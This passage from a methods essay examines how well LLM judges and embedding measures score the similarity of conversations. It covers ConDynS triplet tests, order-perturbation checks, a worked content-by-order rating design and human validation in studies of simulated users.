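The embeddings scored 2% in the adversarial condition because they chose the conversation on the anchor's topic 49 times out of 50. When topic could not separate the candidates, the embeddings did no better than chance. The embedding model also cut off each text after 256 tokens, perhaps the first fifth of an average anchor, so it could not register how most of the conversations developed. An embedding of the whole transcript might have done better with the topic held constant. Another embedding-based measure, BERTScore, scored 10% on transcripts in the adversarial condition.

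Whether 2% is a failure depends on how similarity is defined. The clerk who sorts chats by fault would also pick the conversation on the same topic and score near zero. Jung and colleagues wanted to measure dynamics, and the clerk's choice is wrong by that standard.

Errors caused by topic are harder to excuse in the judge, because its prompt explicitly told it to ignore topic. Its accuracy on transcripts was 68% when both candidates had a different topic from the anchor and 44% when the decoy shared the anchor's topic, a gap that would be fairly unlikely by chance. The instruction therefore seems to have worked only partly. The drop from 58% in the same-topic condition to 44% is too small to add much evidence.

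The judge's accuracy also fell on summaries, from 80% on the same topic to 56%, even though summaries are meant to leave topic out. Some topic may have remained, since Hua and colleagues found that model-written summaries contained more of it than human-written ones, despite instructions to leave it out. But embeddings should pick up any remaining topic, and they scored 66% on summaries in both conditions. When Jung and colleagues had GPT-4o write the summaries instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge scored 70%, 64% and 60% in the three conditions. This decline is much smaller, so at least part of the original drop may be noise.

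### Whose idea of similarity the labels express

The researchers labeled each triplet according to how they made it, without anyone rating the conversations' similarity. A conversation counts as similar to another if it is based on a summary of that conversation, and as less similar if it is based on a summary of the partner.

The first assumption is fairly safe, though a 71-word summary leaves most of a 940-word conversation unspecified. The second relies on the idea that conversations with very different outcomes also had different dynamics. That is plausible in general, but the annotators never saw the outcomes, and Hua and colleagues' own data suggest that the earlier turns often do not reveal them. They had students predict which conversations would end in an attack. The students were right 60% of the time when they read the shortened transcripts and 62% when they read the human-written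 summaries, while chance would give 50%.

Two conversations can still differ in ways that don't predict an attack. In another small check, two annotators read ten transcripts and, for each, picked the matching summary excerpt from three, one of which came from the conversation's partner. They got 10 and 8 right, so readers can use the summaries to tell partners apart. ConDynS's 92% accuracy also implies that most of the triplets contain some consistent difference in the intended direction, because no measure could score that high if the labels were arbitrary. No one has tested whether people would notice the same difference or care about it.

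Finding out how people judge the triplets would not have taken very long. Hua and colleagues' students took 132 seconds on average to read a transcript and make a guess. At that pace, a person could read the three conversations in a triplet in under seven minutes, and five people could each judge all 50 triplets of one condition in about 28 hours in total, a fifth of the time spent writing the summaries. Jung and colleagues are right that the answers would be subjective, but the amount of disagreement would help estimate the human ceiling.

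### Dialogues written from summaries

The test dialogues may favour measures that use summaries, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each match from a short description of tone, strategies and turning points. ConDynS and the summary-based baselines reduce the conversation to the same kind of description, so they partly recover the instructions behind it. A measure that works from raw transcripts is also affected by everything the model made up around those instructions.

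Jung and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by generating the dialogues from human-written summaries and giving the measures machine-written ones, which prevents a model's quirks from appearing on both sides. But the prompt for the machine-written summaries is based on the instructions and examples that Hua and colleagues developed for their human annotators, so both kinds of summary include the same sort of thing. Every baseline did better on summaries than on transcripts in every condition. Summaries may capture dynamics well, or the test may be biased towards summaries, and this design cannot separate the two explanations. Triplets made without summaries, for instance by asking people to write new conversations modelled on an anchor, would help to do so.

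Simulated conversations also differ from real ones. Jung and colleagues noticed less vulgar and explicit language in their simulated conversations and warn that the measure may perform differently on real data. *Real or Robotic?* (2026), which compares 100,000 pairs of simulated and real chats with AI assistants, finds fairly low agreement between the two, including in conversational dynamics.

A study of counselling conversations suggests that the difference may lie in how one turn connects to the next. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label emotions turn by turn in real and generated sessions, then rewrote their generation prompt to ask for more lifelike dynamics. The overall arc moved closer to that of real peer-support chats. Generated clients began to feel better 38% of the way through instead of 26%, compared with 56%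 in the real chats. The turn-by-turn connection hardly changed. The counsellor's emotion carried 0.002 bits of information about the client's next state, up from 0.001, compared with 0.019 in the real chats.

If the debates in the triplets have the same weakness, they follow the outline they were given but lack much of the local back-and-forth that shapes a real argument. A measure that compares outlines would then perform better on them than on pairs of real debates, which can have similar outlines but quite different exchanges. The anchors are real, which limits the problem, but every match and decoy is simulated.

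### ConDynS on real conversations

ConDynS has also produced plausible results on real debates. Jung and colleagues compared 100 ChangeMyView conversations in which the original poster said they had changed their mind with 100 in which the poster did not, all in reply to the same posts. The average similarity was 0.52 among the persuasive conversations and 0.39 among the others. Pairs of conversations that shared a speaker were also slightly more similar (0.37) than pairs that did not (0.35).

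These results show that the score reflects some real property of the conversations, but they are weak evidence that it measures similarity as people see it. People who change their minds tend to say so and to thank whoever persuaded them, so a crude method that only detected agreement and gratitude would also rate the persuasive conversations as similar. Jung and colleagues did not report how the plain judge scored the same conversations, so the two methods can be compared only on the simulated triplets.

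Jung and colleagues also admit that a single score is hard to interpret without a detailed rubric. The triplets don't help, since they test only which of two scores is higher. The method is expensive too. Clustering 200 conversations takes 40,200 calls to the model, two for each conversation and two for each of the 19,900 pairs. Jung and colleagues describe ConDynS as a starting point, developed mainly on one forum, whose summary prompt needs rewriting for other kinds of conversation. They rewrote it for scripts of the television series *Friends* and for German Wikipedia discussions and got groups that looked sensible, but they built no triplets for either.

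### Turn order and the lead of ConDynS

Jung and colleagues conclude that ConDynS's lead over the baselines shows the importance of accounting for order. The comparison can't support this, because the plain judge was also told to consider order, and ConDynS differs from it in many other ways. ConDynS summarises, scores patterns one at a time, works in both directions and includes examples of how to score. It also has the model write a short analysis before each score, while the judge had to give its score before its reason. Any of these differences could improve accuracy even if accounting for order didn't help.

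In the main test, ConDynS ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and the judge on a version of GPT-4o. This difference does not explain the gap, because when Jung and colleagues ran ConDynS on GPT-4o, it scored 92%, 98% and 96%, well above the judge's results on summaries. Both models date from early 2025 or before, and a current one might do much better with the plain prompt. The judge might also have done better if it had received the whole triplet and chosen between the candidates, because the odd-one-out format often beat numeric scores in *IDEAlign*.

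Removing the instructions about order and spacing from the scoring prompt, or shuffling the list of patterns before scoring, would show how much order contributes. The appendices report neither test. The closest variant compares two pattern lists, but those lists are also ordered, so its lower accuracy does not measure the effect of order.

Even without those instructions, ConDynS might do just as well on these triplets. The match and the decoy come from summaries of two different conversations, so they usually differ in which patterns they contain as well as in their order. If the speakers in the anchor stay civil and those in the decoy trade insults, a measure that only counted insults would give the right answer. A test of turn order needs a decoy with the anchor's own moves in a different order, like the second kettle chat or a transcript with its turns shuffled.

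## Controlled edits that separate turn order from content

A perturbation test changes one thing about a dialogue and measures how far the similarity score moves. If A is the anchor, B is the dialogue to compare with it and B′ is an edited copy of B, the effect of the edit is

s(A, B) − s(A, B′).

Pairs from a real archive seldom isolate the effect of turn order, because two support chats with different turn orders usually also differ in topic, length and mood. A developer can test a judge on some edits without asking people for ratings, because the right response follows from what similarity means. But only people can say how much a change in turn order should move the score.

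### Checks that need no raters

The simplest check compares a dialogue with itself. The score s(A, A) should be at the top of the scale, and no other dialogue should score higher against A. Almost any measure passes, including a count of shared words, so a pass means little. A failure suggests that the score depends partly on something other than similarity, such as how pleasant or well written the dialogue is, so the test set should include rambling and hostile chats. A harder version compares the dialogue with a copy that differs only in what the prompt tells the judge to ignore, such as order numbers, or style in the formal rewrites from *IDEAlign*. The score should stay the same.

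Repeating the same request shows how much the score varies by itself, and the other checks need this figure as a baseline. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, show why. They gave 18 models that read text and images the same questions with the material in six different orders, and counted the questions on which a model's answer changed at least once. For two Google models, they also sent a single order six times and subtracted the second rate from the first:

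Δ_order = (flip rate across orders) − (flip rate on identical input).

On questions about sets of medical images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer to 10% of the questions when the order changed and to 3% when the input was identical. For Gemini-Flash 3 the rates were 14% and 10%, so most of its apparent order effect was noise, even with the randomness setting at zero. These models were not judging similarity, but the order effect on a judge can be estimated the same way, by subtracting the rate of change on identical input from the rate when the order changes.

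Flip rates also grow with the number of runs, so rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. If a judge gives something other than its usual yes-or-no answer on 5% of runs, its answers will disagree on 9.5% of items in two runs and on 26.5% in six.

The symmetry check swaps the two transcripts and compares s(A, B) with s(B, A). For numeric scores, squared differences make the noise easy to remove. If each score has random noise with variance σ², and m is the average score over many runs, then

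average of [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]² = [m(A, B) − m(B, A)]² + 2σ².

When a judge scores the same pair of dialogues twice in the same order, the squared difference between the two scores averages 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the score across repeat runs. Subtracting this from the average squared difference after a swap leaves the part due to presentation order. For example, if the average squared difference is 0.41 after a swap and 0.32 between repeats, the remainder is 0.09. Its square root is 0.3, so presentation order shifts the score by about 0.3 points.

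Some studies use a fixed tolerance instead. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), in which language models debate whether a news item is fake, changed which side spoke first and treated a change of up to 5 points on a 35-point scale as strong consistency. For similarity scores, a tolerance of a seventh of the scale could easily hide the difference between a good simulated user and a mediocre one.

The check also needs items for which order doesn't matter. Paruchuri and colleagues dropped 52 of the 70 items in one dataset because the question or its answer options referred to an image by its position. Prompts that name one transcript as the reference are unsuitable for the same reason.

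### Presentation order in single decisions

Presentation order matters most when a judge must choose between two candidates, as in a triplet. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studied a similar format, in which a panel of language models picks the better of two answers. One of its tasks asks for two rhymes for "moon", and the answers are "Soon, Loon" and "Clone, June, Nore, Tune". The swap reverses the order of the answers and changes nothing else. Suppose that a judge picks the first answer with probability 0.8, both before and after the swap. Its probability of picking "Soon, Loon" then falls from 0.8 to 0.2, because it favors the first position regardless of which answer is there.

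Ba and colleagues wanted to identify individual decisions that should not be trusted, since a judge can be good on average but unreliable on a particular item. In one case from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, every judge on the panel chose the same answer, but the human vote went to the other. This item's estimated sensitivity to perturbation was as high as any in the reference sample, and the only perturbation in that dataset was swapping the order of the two answers. If several judges share a bias toward the first position, their agreement adds little evidence.

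The estimate comes from a statistical model that gives each judge one average order effect and then calculates how far this effect would move the judge's answer on each item. The answer moves most where the judge's preference is close to even. A high rank therefore marks an item on which a typical order effect could matter a lot. The judges did not necessarily reverse their votes on that item after the swap, and Ba and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

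The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the scores, as Han and colleagues did in *Judge's Verdict*. This guarantees a symmetric score. For triplets, a developer can count a choice as a tie if it changes when the candidates are swapped. Telling the model about the problem seems to work less well. When Paruchuri and colleagues added a disclaimer about order to the prompt, the flip rate rose by an average of two percentage points across five models.

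Averaging removes the asymmetry from the final score, but it doesn't fix bad scores. For example, a judge that scores only by topic is already perfectly symmetric, so averaging leaves its scores unchanged.

Graded edits test whether the score falls as changes accumulate. A program can replace one turn in a copy of A with a turn from an unrelated chat, then replace a second, then a third. The score against A should never rise by more than the noise. Each version has to include all the earlier replacements, because losing the one sentence that refuses a refund may change a dialogue more than losing three greetings. A score that stays the same after a replacement is not necessarily an error, since a judge that favours multiples of five can't register every small change. This check tests only the direction of the change. People would have to judge whether the third replacement should lower the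 score by one point or three.

### What shuffling experiments have found

Models that score similarity well can be almost insensitive to word order. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested this on single sentences with models built on BERT, an early and widely used language model. The researchers took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5 and shuffled all the words in one sentence of each pair. The Spearman correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings fell only from 0.897 to 0.878. The distribution of the models' scores hardly changed either, which rules out a large uniform drop that the correlation would not show.

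They also used pairs of questions from Quora, which the models had to classify by whether both questions had the same meaning. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" was shuffled into "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" Across the dataset, the models kept 83% of their correct answers after such shuffles, while guessing would have got 50% right.

These kinds of model can detect word order. When Pham and colleagues trained them to recognise ungrammatical sentences, they rejected nearly all of the shuffled ones. A likely explanation is that shared words predict human similarity ratings so well on natural pairs that training on those pairs does little to make a model use word order. The same could be true of an LLM judge comparing whole dialogues. If so, testing the judge on natural pairs would not reveal the problem, because a judge that ignored order would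 do nearly as well as one that used it.

Early dialogue systems had related problems. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, found that a network trained to score chatbot replies could give odd results when they only reversed the words. Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, shuffled whole turns. They trained some chatbots on everyday English conversations in their original order and others on conversations with the turns shuffled, then tested how much useful information the networks' internal representations contained. Shuffling lowered average accuracy by at most two percentage points across eight tasks, such as identifying a speaker's intent or the topic of a conversation.

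Saleh and colleagues conclude that the models made little use of the turn-taking structure of dialogue, but the evidence is mixed. Several of the tasks involve a single question or request, so turn order could hardly have helped. Shuffling the turns also made the models worse at predicting the next turn in ordinary conversations. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about two points on average, with increases of 5% to 19% depending on the model. Saleh and colleagues call this minor, but a 19% rise is not negligible.

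None of these experiments tested an LLM judge, and all the models in them are far out of date. The more recent evidence is also indirect. Paruchuri and colleagues reordered the turns of synthetic dialogues and asked Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3 questions about them. The answers changed on between 8.5% and 18.5% of the items. Turn order can therefore affect a recent model's answers about a dialogue, but some of the changes may be noise, because the researchers don't report how often answers changed when the same dialogues were rerun without reordering. They left the result out of their main findings. A model can also use turn order to answer a question and still give it little weight in a similarity score.

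### Reordered dialogues that still make sense

Random shuffling is a weak test of how turn order affects similarity scores because it can also make a dialogue incoherent. In a shuffled support chat, the agent may apologise for a fault that nobody has reported yet or answer a question that comes six turns later. A judge may then give the shuffled copy a low score because it makes no sense, not because the order differs. People might do the same, so even perfect agreement between people and the judge would not show which of the two caused the low scores.

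Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, faced a version of this problem with documents. A model they trained to tell real news articles from shuffled ones was right 97.8% of the time. They suspected that it had learned to detect signs of shuffling, such as a "they" that referred to nobody, rather than coherence in general. So they tried cutting each text into blocks of k sentences and shuffling the blocks, which keeps the sentences within each block in order and separates fewer neighboring sentences.

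When Laban and colleagues shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles, people identified the original 97.5% of the time if single sentences moved and 94.0% if blocks of five did, though they took longer with the larger blocks. On the same articles, the language model GPT-2, without special training, fell from 95.3% to 85.3%. On Reddit posts, its accuracy fell to 53.8% with blocks of five, close to chance, but the study did not test people on those posts. Block size affects what a shuffle measures because a model can detect moved single sentences by finding bad joins, but has to rely more on how the text develops when the blocks are larger.

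In dialogue, the natural block is an exchange, meaning a question or request with its answer. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) compared shuffling whole exchanges with shuffling only the questions in 10,000 conversations between users and assistants. Its consistency score depends on how far each answer reuses names and things from earlier turns and how many new ones it introduces. Shuffling whole exchanges lowered the score from 0.599 to 0.596, while shuffling only the questions, which mismatched them with the answers, lowered it to 0.547.

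Part of that contrast comes from the score itself. It averages reuse and novelty, and a move that turns a repeated name into a new one lowers the first and raises the second. But the pattern supports the suspicion that a turn-by-turn shuffle mainly tests whether questions and answers still fit together. (Li and colleagues also group dialogues by what they call a query trajectory, but despite its name this is another average of embeddings and ignores order.)

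The best reply to the objection that reordering makes a dialogue incoherent is to move whole exchanges, and only where the result still makes sense. *MORTAR* (2024) tests chatbots partly by shuffling whole question rounds, and notes that this can change whether a question is answerable. For example, "Which of those is cheaper?" has no answer before somebody has listed the options.

Suppose instead that a customer asks for a copy of an invoice, corrects a phone number and asks about Sunday opening hours. These exchanges make sense in all six orders. But hardly anyone would care about their order, so a judge that gave all six versions the same score would probably agree with people.

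A more useful edit produces two sensible dialogues that mean different things. In one invented chat, a customer threatens to cancel, the agent offers a discount, and the customer agrees to think about it. In another, the agent opens with the discount and the customer then threatens to cancel. The discount seems to make the customer reconsider in the first chat but fails in the second. Reversing the complaint and the apology in the kettle chats works the same way. Somebody usually has to write these edits by hand because a few connecting words must change, and those changes should be as small as possible.

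Two controls can help to rule out incoherence as the explanation. First, raters who haven't seen the anchor can score how much sense each edited dialogue makes, and researchers can keep only the edits that score as well as the originals. Second, researchers can have the judge compare an edited dialogue with an exact copy of itself. If the similarity score is below the maximum, the judge is marking the dialogue down for incoherence. A maximum score is weaker evidence, since the judge may give it to any two identical texts, even incoherent ones.

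### Scoring the order explicitly

A researcher can score turn order separately rather than rely on a judge to give it the right weight. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this for novels in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*. They had language models continue a novel in its author's style and compared the result with the real next chapters. GPT-4 Turbo first turned each text into a list of events, each with its characters, place and main action. A formula then scored the similarity of every pair of events, weighting the action at 50%, the characters at 35% and the place at 15%.

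Next, an algorithm found the best one-to-one matching between the two lists and threw out any match with a similarity below 0.5. Kendall's τ compared the positions of the remaining events. The structural score was

S = 0.6 × (average similarity of matched events) + 0.2 × (share of events matched) + 0.2 × τ.

For dialogues, the events would be moves such as a complaint or an offer. The two kettle chats contain the same two moves in opposite orders, so the first two terms are at their maximum and τ is −1. If τ enters the sum without rescaling, S = 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

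If both chats continue with a question about the refund and a thank-you, in the same order, only one of the six comparisons between moves is reversed, so τ rises to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and S to 0.93. The same reversal of complaint and apology lowers S by 0.4 in the short chats and by 0.07 in the longer ones. A manager reading the chats might well think the reversal mattered equally in both, but Kendall's τ counts reversals without weighting them by importance.

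Chats also contain many repeated turns, like "ok" and "thanks", and matching the first "thanks" in one chat with the last in another makes the order look reversed when it isn't. A dialogue version would have to drop such turns or match them by position as well as meaning. It should probably also match only turns by the same speaker, as Lavi and colleagues' edit distance does.

The researchers chose the weights themselves, and no human ratings support the weight of 0.2 for τ. Five literature students rated a selection of the continuations for structure, using a rubric that covered events, characters and event order. Across the eleven ways of prompting the models, the students' average ratings have a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the average structural scores. That is moderately encouraging, but the two averages cover different sets of continuations, and neither isolates order.

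Even so, an explicit score has an advantage over a judge's single number because it can measure content and order separately. ConDynS includes the order of patterns in each pattern's score. A developer who cares about order can look at τ alone, or fit the weights to human ratings of dialogues that vary in both content and order.

### Crossing content with order

A two-by-two design provides such ratings. Each anchor gets four comparison dialogues: one with the same content in the same order, one with the same content reordered, one with different content in the same order, and one that differs in both. Dialogues about different things have no turns in common, so "the same order" has to mean the same sequence of moves. For example, a complaint about a kettle, an apology and a refund might become a complaint about a train ticket, an apology and a refund.

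All four dialogues should be worded differently from the anchor. If the first were an exact copy, the judge could give it a perfect score just because the text matched, which would exaggerate how much every other change lowers the score. People and the judge then rate all four pairs under the same instructions. Each rater should see only one pair per anchor, because anyone who sees all four will quickly guess what the study is about.

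Here are invented average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Same order | Different order |
|---|---|---|
| Same content | People 4.6, judge 4.7 | People 3.1, judge 4.4 |
| Different content | People 2.9, judge 2.0 | People 1.2, judge 1.1 |

The judge ranks the four conditions exactly as people do, so the rank correlation is 1. Pearson's correlation is about 0.86, which is above the first cut-off in *Judge's Verdict*. The judge would look very good if only these two figures were reported.

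The effects of the edits tell a different story. The cost of reordering is the average drop from the left column to the right:

people: [(4.6 − 3.1) + (2.9 − 1.2)] / 2 = 1.6
judge: [(4.7 − 4.4) + (2.0 − 1.1)] / 2 = 0.6.

The cost of changing the content is the average drop from the top row to the bottom:

people: [(4.6 − 2.9) + (3.1 − 1.2)] / 2 = 1.8
judge: [(4.7 − 2.0) + (4.4 − 1.1)] / 2 = 3.0.

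People treat changes to content and changes to order as almost equally serious, but changing the content affects the judge's score five times as much as changing the order. The gap between the judge and people is widest when the content stays the same and only the order changes, which may also be where it does the most harm. In that case, reordering lowers people's scores by 1.5 points and the judge's by only 0.3. A simulated customer who raises all the right points in the wrong order would get 4.4 from this judge and 3.1 from people.

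The correlations don't show this because they depend mostly on the two extreme conditions, where people and the judge agree. A judge that ignored order, giving 4.55 to both pairs with the same content and 1.55 to the others, would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with these human averages.

Even within the example, the ratio of 1.6 to 1.8 depends on how drastic the edits are, so it is not a general fact about people. Moving one minor exchange would lower the similarity score less than reversing the whole chat, and replacing a kettle with a toaster would lower it less than replacing the kettle with a train ticket. The design can show whether people and the judge respond alike to the same edits. If the judge uses a narrower part of the scale than people do, it is fairer to compare proportions. Here, order accounts for 47% of the combined drop in score with people (1.6 out of 3.4) and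 17% with the judge (0.6 out of 3.6).

The four averages also don't show how much the effects vary between anchors. For each anchor, a study should calculate how much reordering lowers the human score and the judge's score, take the difference between the two drops, and then average these differences across anchors. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 40 anchors, the standard error is 1.5/√40, or 0.24, so a 95% interval around the observed gap of 1.0 would run from about 0.5 to 1.5. With ten anchors, it would run from about −0.1 to 2.1, and the study could not rule out that reordering lowers both scores equally. Forty anchors make 160 pairs, so five raters per pair would give 800 ratings, a manageable number for chats of ordinary length.

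### Whether order should matter

This design needs the human ratings because a judge that ignores turn order is not necessarily wrong. Sensitivity to reordering is a defect for someone who sorts travel bookings by what the customer wanted, as it is in *TaskDiff*. But for someone who trains agents to calm angry customers, it matters a great deal whether the apology comes before or after the complaint.

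The raters should therefore know what the scores are for. If the manager who trains agents asks people to rate the four kinds of pair by how the agent handled the customer, their averages may resemble those in the table. The judge would then need a different prompt or an additional score for turn order. The clerk who sorts chats by the fault reported might get human averages that hardly change when the turns are reordered. The judge's drop of 0.6 for reordering would then be too large, and a measure that ignored turn order would do better.

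## Human checks inside studies of simulated users

Researchers who rely on similarity scores seldom run a check as elaborate as the two-by-two design. Four papers on simulated people report smaller checks, in which a few people rated 50 to 300 items and the researchers measured how well the model judge agreed with them. *MirrorBench* checked scores for whole conversations, as did Mehri and colleagues. *TwinVoice* checked scores for single replies, and *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) did the same for simulated interviews with public figures.

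| Study | What the judge compares | Scale | Raters | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues | User behaviour in whole conversations | 1–10 | The researchers | 100 pairs of simulations with unequal scores | 88% agreement |
| *MirrorBench* | User style in whole conversations | 0–1 | Experts | 50 or 100 conversations in each of four conditions | Spearman's ρ of 0.607–0.697 |
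| Li and colleagues | Content of single answers | 1–5 | Two annotators and an adjudicator | 300 pairs of answers with unequal scores | 45.6–100% agreement, depending on the gap |
| *TwinVoice* | Opinion, reasoning and style of single replies | 1–5 | Three experts | 50 replies | Spearman's ρ of 0.591 |

### Whole conversations

Mehri and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reads a real conversation with an AI assistant and a simulated one, and rates how faithfully the simulated user behaves like the real user. It scores five aspects from 1 to 10: writing style, persistence, ways of making requests, reactions to the assistant, and the background the user supplies. It then gives an overall score on the same scale. Mehri and colleagues prompt it to ignore the topic and to use the assistant's turns only as context.

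For the human check, the researchers took 100 real conversations and two simulations of each. One simulation used a description of the user written by a small off-the-shelf model, and the other used one written by the same model after training. They kept only the pairs in which the judge had scored the two simulations differently. Without seeing the scores or knowing which simulation was which, the researchers then picked the simulation in each pair that they thought was more faithful to the original user.

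| Gap between the judge's two scores | Agreement | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33 of 41 (80.5%) | 66–90% |
| 2 points | 17 of 20 (85.0%) | 64–95% |
| 3 points or more | 38 of 39 (97.4%) | 87–100% |
| All pairs | 88 of 100 (88.0%) | 80–93% |

This is good evidence that a recent model can compare whole conversations much as people do, at least when the difference is large. But the human raters had designed the study, so they probably shared the idea of faithful behaviour written into the prompt. They report only one set of labels and give no figure for how often two raters would agree.

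The pairs may also have been easy to judge. Each one compared a trained model with its untrained version, and over the full evaluation the trained model's simulations averaged 4.95 while the untrained model's averaged 3.41. If the weaker simulations tended to end too early or to cram several questions into one message, raters and judge could agree by noticing only that. The judge's prompt includes the number of user turns in each conversation and lists such habits as faults.

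Another experiment in the paper suggests that the score partly reflects how lifelike a simulated user is in general. Adding a description of the behaviour of someone other than the target user still raised the score. For the trained models, a description taken from another of the target user's conversations raised it further, but only modestly. A harder check would pair a simulation of the target user with an equally lifelike simulation of another user doing the same task, so that raters would have to recognise the individual.

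*MirrorBench* uses a narrower judge, which compares the style, tone and naturalness of the user's turns in two transcripts and ignores what the user says. The simulated conversation has as many turns as the real one, and the assistant model receives the real conversation so that the simulated one stays close to it. A simulated user therefore can't stop early or stray far from the real conversation, which removes many of the differences that Mehri and colleagues' judge has to detect. The conversations are also short, averaging two to seven turns depending on the dataset.

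The benchmark's "human–human" control compares a human conversation with itself, not two people with each other, so it does not give a human ceiling.

Simulated users played by Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.61 on conversations from Chatbot Arena, well below a control close to 1. How poor that score is depends on how two real people with the same goal would score against each other. If they would score only 0.6, the simulated user is as close to the original as another person would be. Finding out would require conversations in which different people pursue the same goal.

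*MirrorBench* also had experts rate 100 of these Chatbot Arena conversations without seeing the judge's scores. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.697 with those of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4. In three further conditions with 50 conversations each, the correlations were 0.607, 0.624 and 0.686. Each figure covers conversations by a single simulator, so the judge could not achieve a high correlation merely by telling a good simulator from a bad one.

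The paper gives no figure for agreement among the experts, so it is unclear how close 0.697 is to the best possible result. The sampling may also have raised it. The researchers spread the 100 conversations across the range of the judge's scores, which probably gave them more very high and very low scores than an ordinary sample has. If u is the ordinary standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by the standard deviation in the sample, the correlation in ordinary use would be about

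r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

This assumes that human ratings rise with the judge's scores along a straight line, with even scatter around it. If the sample's scores were one and a half times as spread out as usual, u would be 2/3 and the correlation would fall from 0.697 to about 0.54.

The researchers also varied how much the simulator knew about the user. With GPT-4o as the simulator on Chatbot Arena, the average score was 0.554 with a full description of the user's intent, tone and persona, 0.548 with only a topic phrase, and 0.156 with no information. The score clearly distinguishes a simulator given at least a topic from one given nothing. The small drop from 0.554 to 0.548 is harder to explain, because the topic phrase omits the tone and persona, which a style score should reflect. Either GPT-4o made little use of them, or the judge did not detect the difference.

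A simulator that scores higher on similarity can also score lower on human-likeness. On the same dataset, GPT-4o beat Claude Sonnet 4 on similarity to the original user (0.554 against 0.446). When the judge had to pick the more human-sounding user, Claude's simulated users scored 65% against real ones and GPT-4o's scored 50%. The two simulators therefore rank in opposite orders on these measures, although *MirrorBench* describes its judge-based measures as agreeing on a stable ordering.

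### Single replies

Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer interview questions as a particular public figure, then compared its answers with the person's real answers. A language-model judge scores how well the core ideas and important details match, from 1 to 5, and is instructed not to penalise different wording. The real answers average about 85 words, and turn order is not part of the comparison.

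Two trained annotators saw a question, the real answer and two simulated answers that the judge had scored differently. They chose the simulated answer that better matched the real one or marked a tie. A third person settled the 91 cases (30.3%) on which they disagreed.

| Gap between the judge's two scores | Share of the 300 pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33.7% | 45.6% |
| 2 points | 33.3% | 74.5% |
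| 3 points | 26.0% | 93.6% |
| 4 points | 7.0% | 100% |

The annotators agreed with each other on only 69.7% of the pairs. Li and colleagues don't report how the disagreements were distributed, but many were probably over pairs whose scores were one point apart. If so, even an excellent judge would have had trouble with those pairs, because people also found the right answer unclear.

The researchers checked a second score, which compares personality, without human raters. A judge read a celebrity's interview answers and rated five traits as low, neutral or high. Profiles from older and newer interviews with the same celebrity matched by 89.4% on average. This shows that the profiles are stable, but a judge that gave every celebrity the same profile would score 100%. Comparing profiles of different celebrities would show how much of the 89.4% comes from recognising the individual.

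*TwinVoice* has its judge, GPT-5, compare replies more broadly, scoring how well a generated reply matches the real one in opinion, in reasoning and facts, and in style. A major failure in any of these limits the score to 2. The human raters used the same rubric, so their scores can be fairly compared with the judge's. They rated only Chinese material, however, so the check seems to have covered only the social-media part of the benchmark, about 35% of its items. The rest consists of Telegram messages in several languages and dialogue from English novels.

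The seven models averaged between 1.47 and 1.67 on the Telegram messages, much lower than their 2.39 to 2.77 on social media. A good correlation on Chinese posts is weak support for ranking the models on messages in other languages, where their averages differ by at most 0.20.

The judge agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.591 against 0.605), but this is less impressive after correcting for attenuation. If 0.591 is the judge's correlation with individual raters, its correlation with their underlying shared opinion is about 0.591/√0.605, or 0.76. If 0.591 is its correlation with the average of all three raters, the estimate drops to about 0.65. With only 50 replies, the 95% interval around 0.591 runs from about 0.37 to 0.75.

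The measure in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* is closer to Li and colleagues' score, since a reply scores higher for covering the key points of the real one. A reply that makes all the right points in completely the wrong voice could get 5 from Li and colleagues' judge and 2 from the judge in *TwinVoice*. Both scores could be correct under their own prompts, so a human check of one measure doesn't validate the other.

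### How the mix of gaps changes the result

Agreement in Li and colleagues' check rises steeply with the gap between scores, so the overall figure depends on how many pairs of each kind the sample contains. The overall agreement is the sum of the shares multiplied by the agreement rates:

0.337 × 45.6% + 0.333 × 74.5% + 0.260 × 93.6% + 0.070 × 100% = 71.5%.

The researchers chose this mix to test the judge at different levels of difficulty. A developer who compares two good simulators will meet a different one. Here is the same calculation for two invented mixes, with the agreement at each gap left unchanged:

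| Sample | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' sample | 33.7% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 7.0% | 71.5% |
| Mostly small gaps | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 56.3% |
| Mostly large gaps | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 86.9% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. Someone advertising it could choose pairs with large gaps and report 87%, but the same judge might get 56% when used to compare similar methods.

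Mehri and colleagues' result is less sensitive to this, because their judge did well even on small gaps. If 70% of the pairs were one point apart, 20% two points apart and 10% further apart, its agreement would fall from 88% to 83%. But that estimate depends mainly on the 41 pairs with a one-point gap. If the true agreement on such pairs were 66%, the bottom of the interval, the overall figure would be 73%.

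The two tables of gaps don't show that Mehri and colleagues' judge is better, because the scales, tasks, raters and treatment of ties differ. One point is a quarter of the range on a scale from 1 to 5 but only a ninth on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Pairs with equal scores

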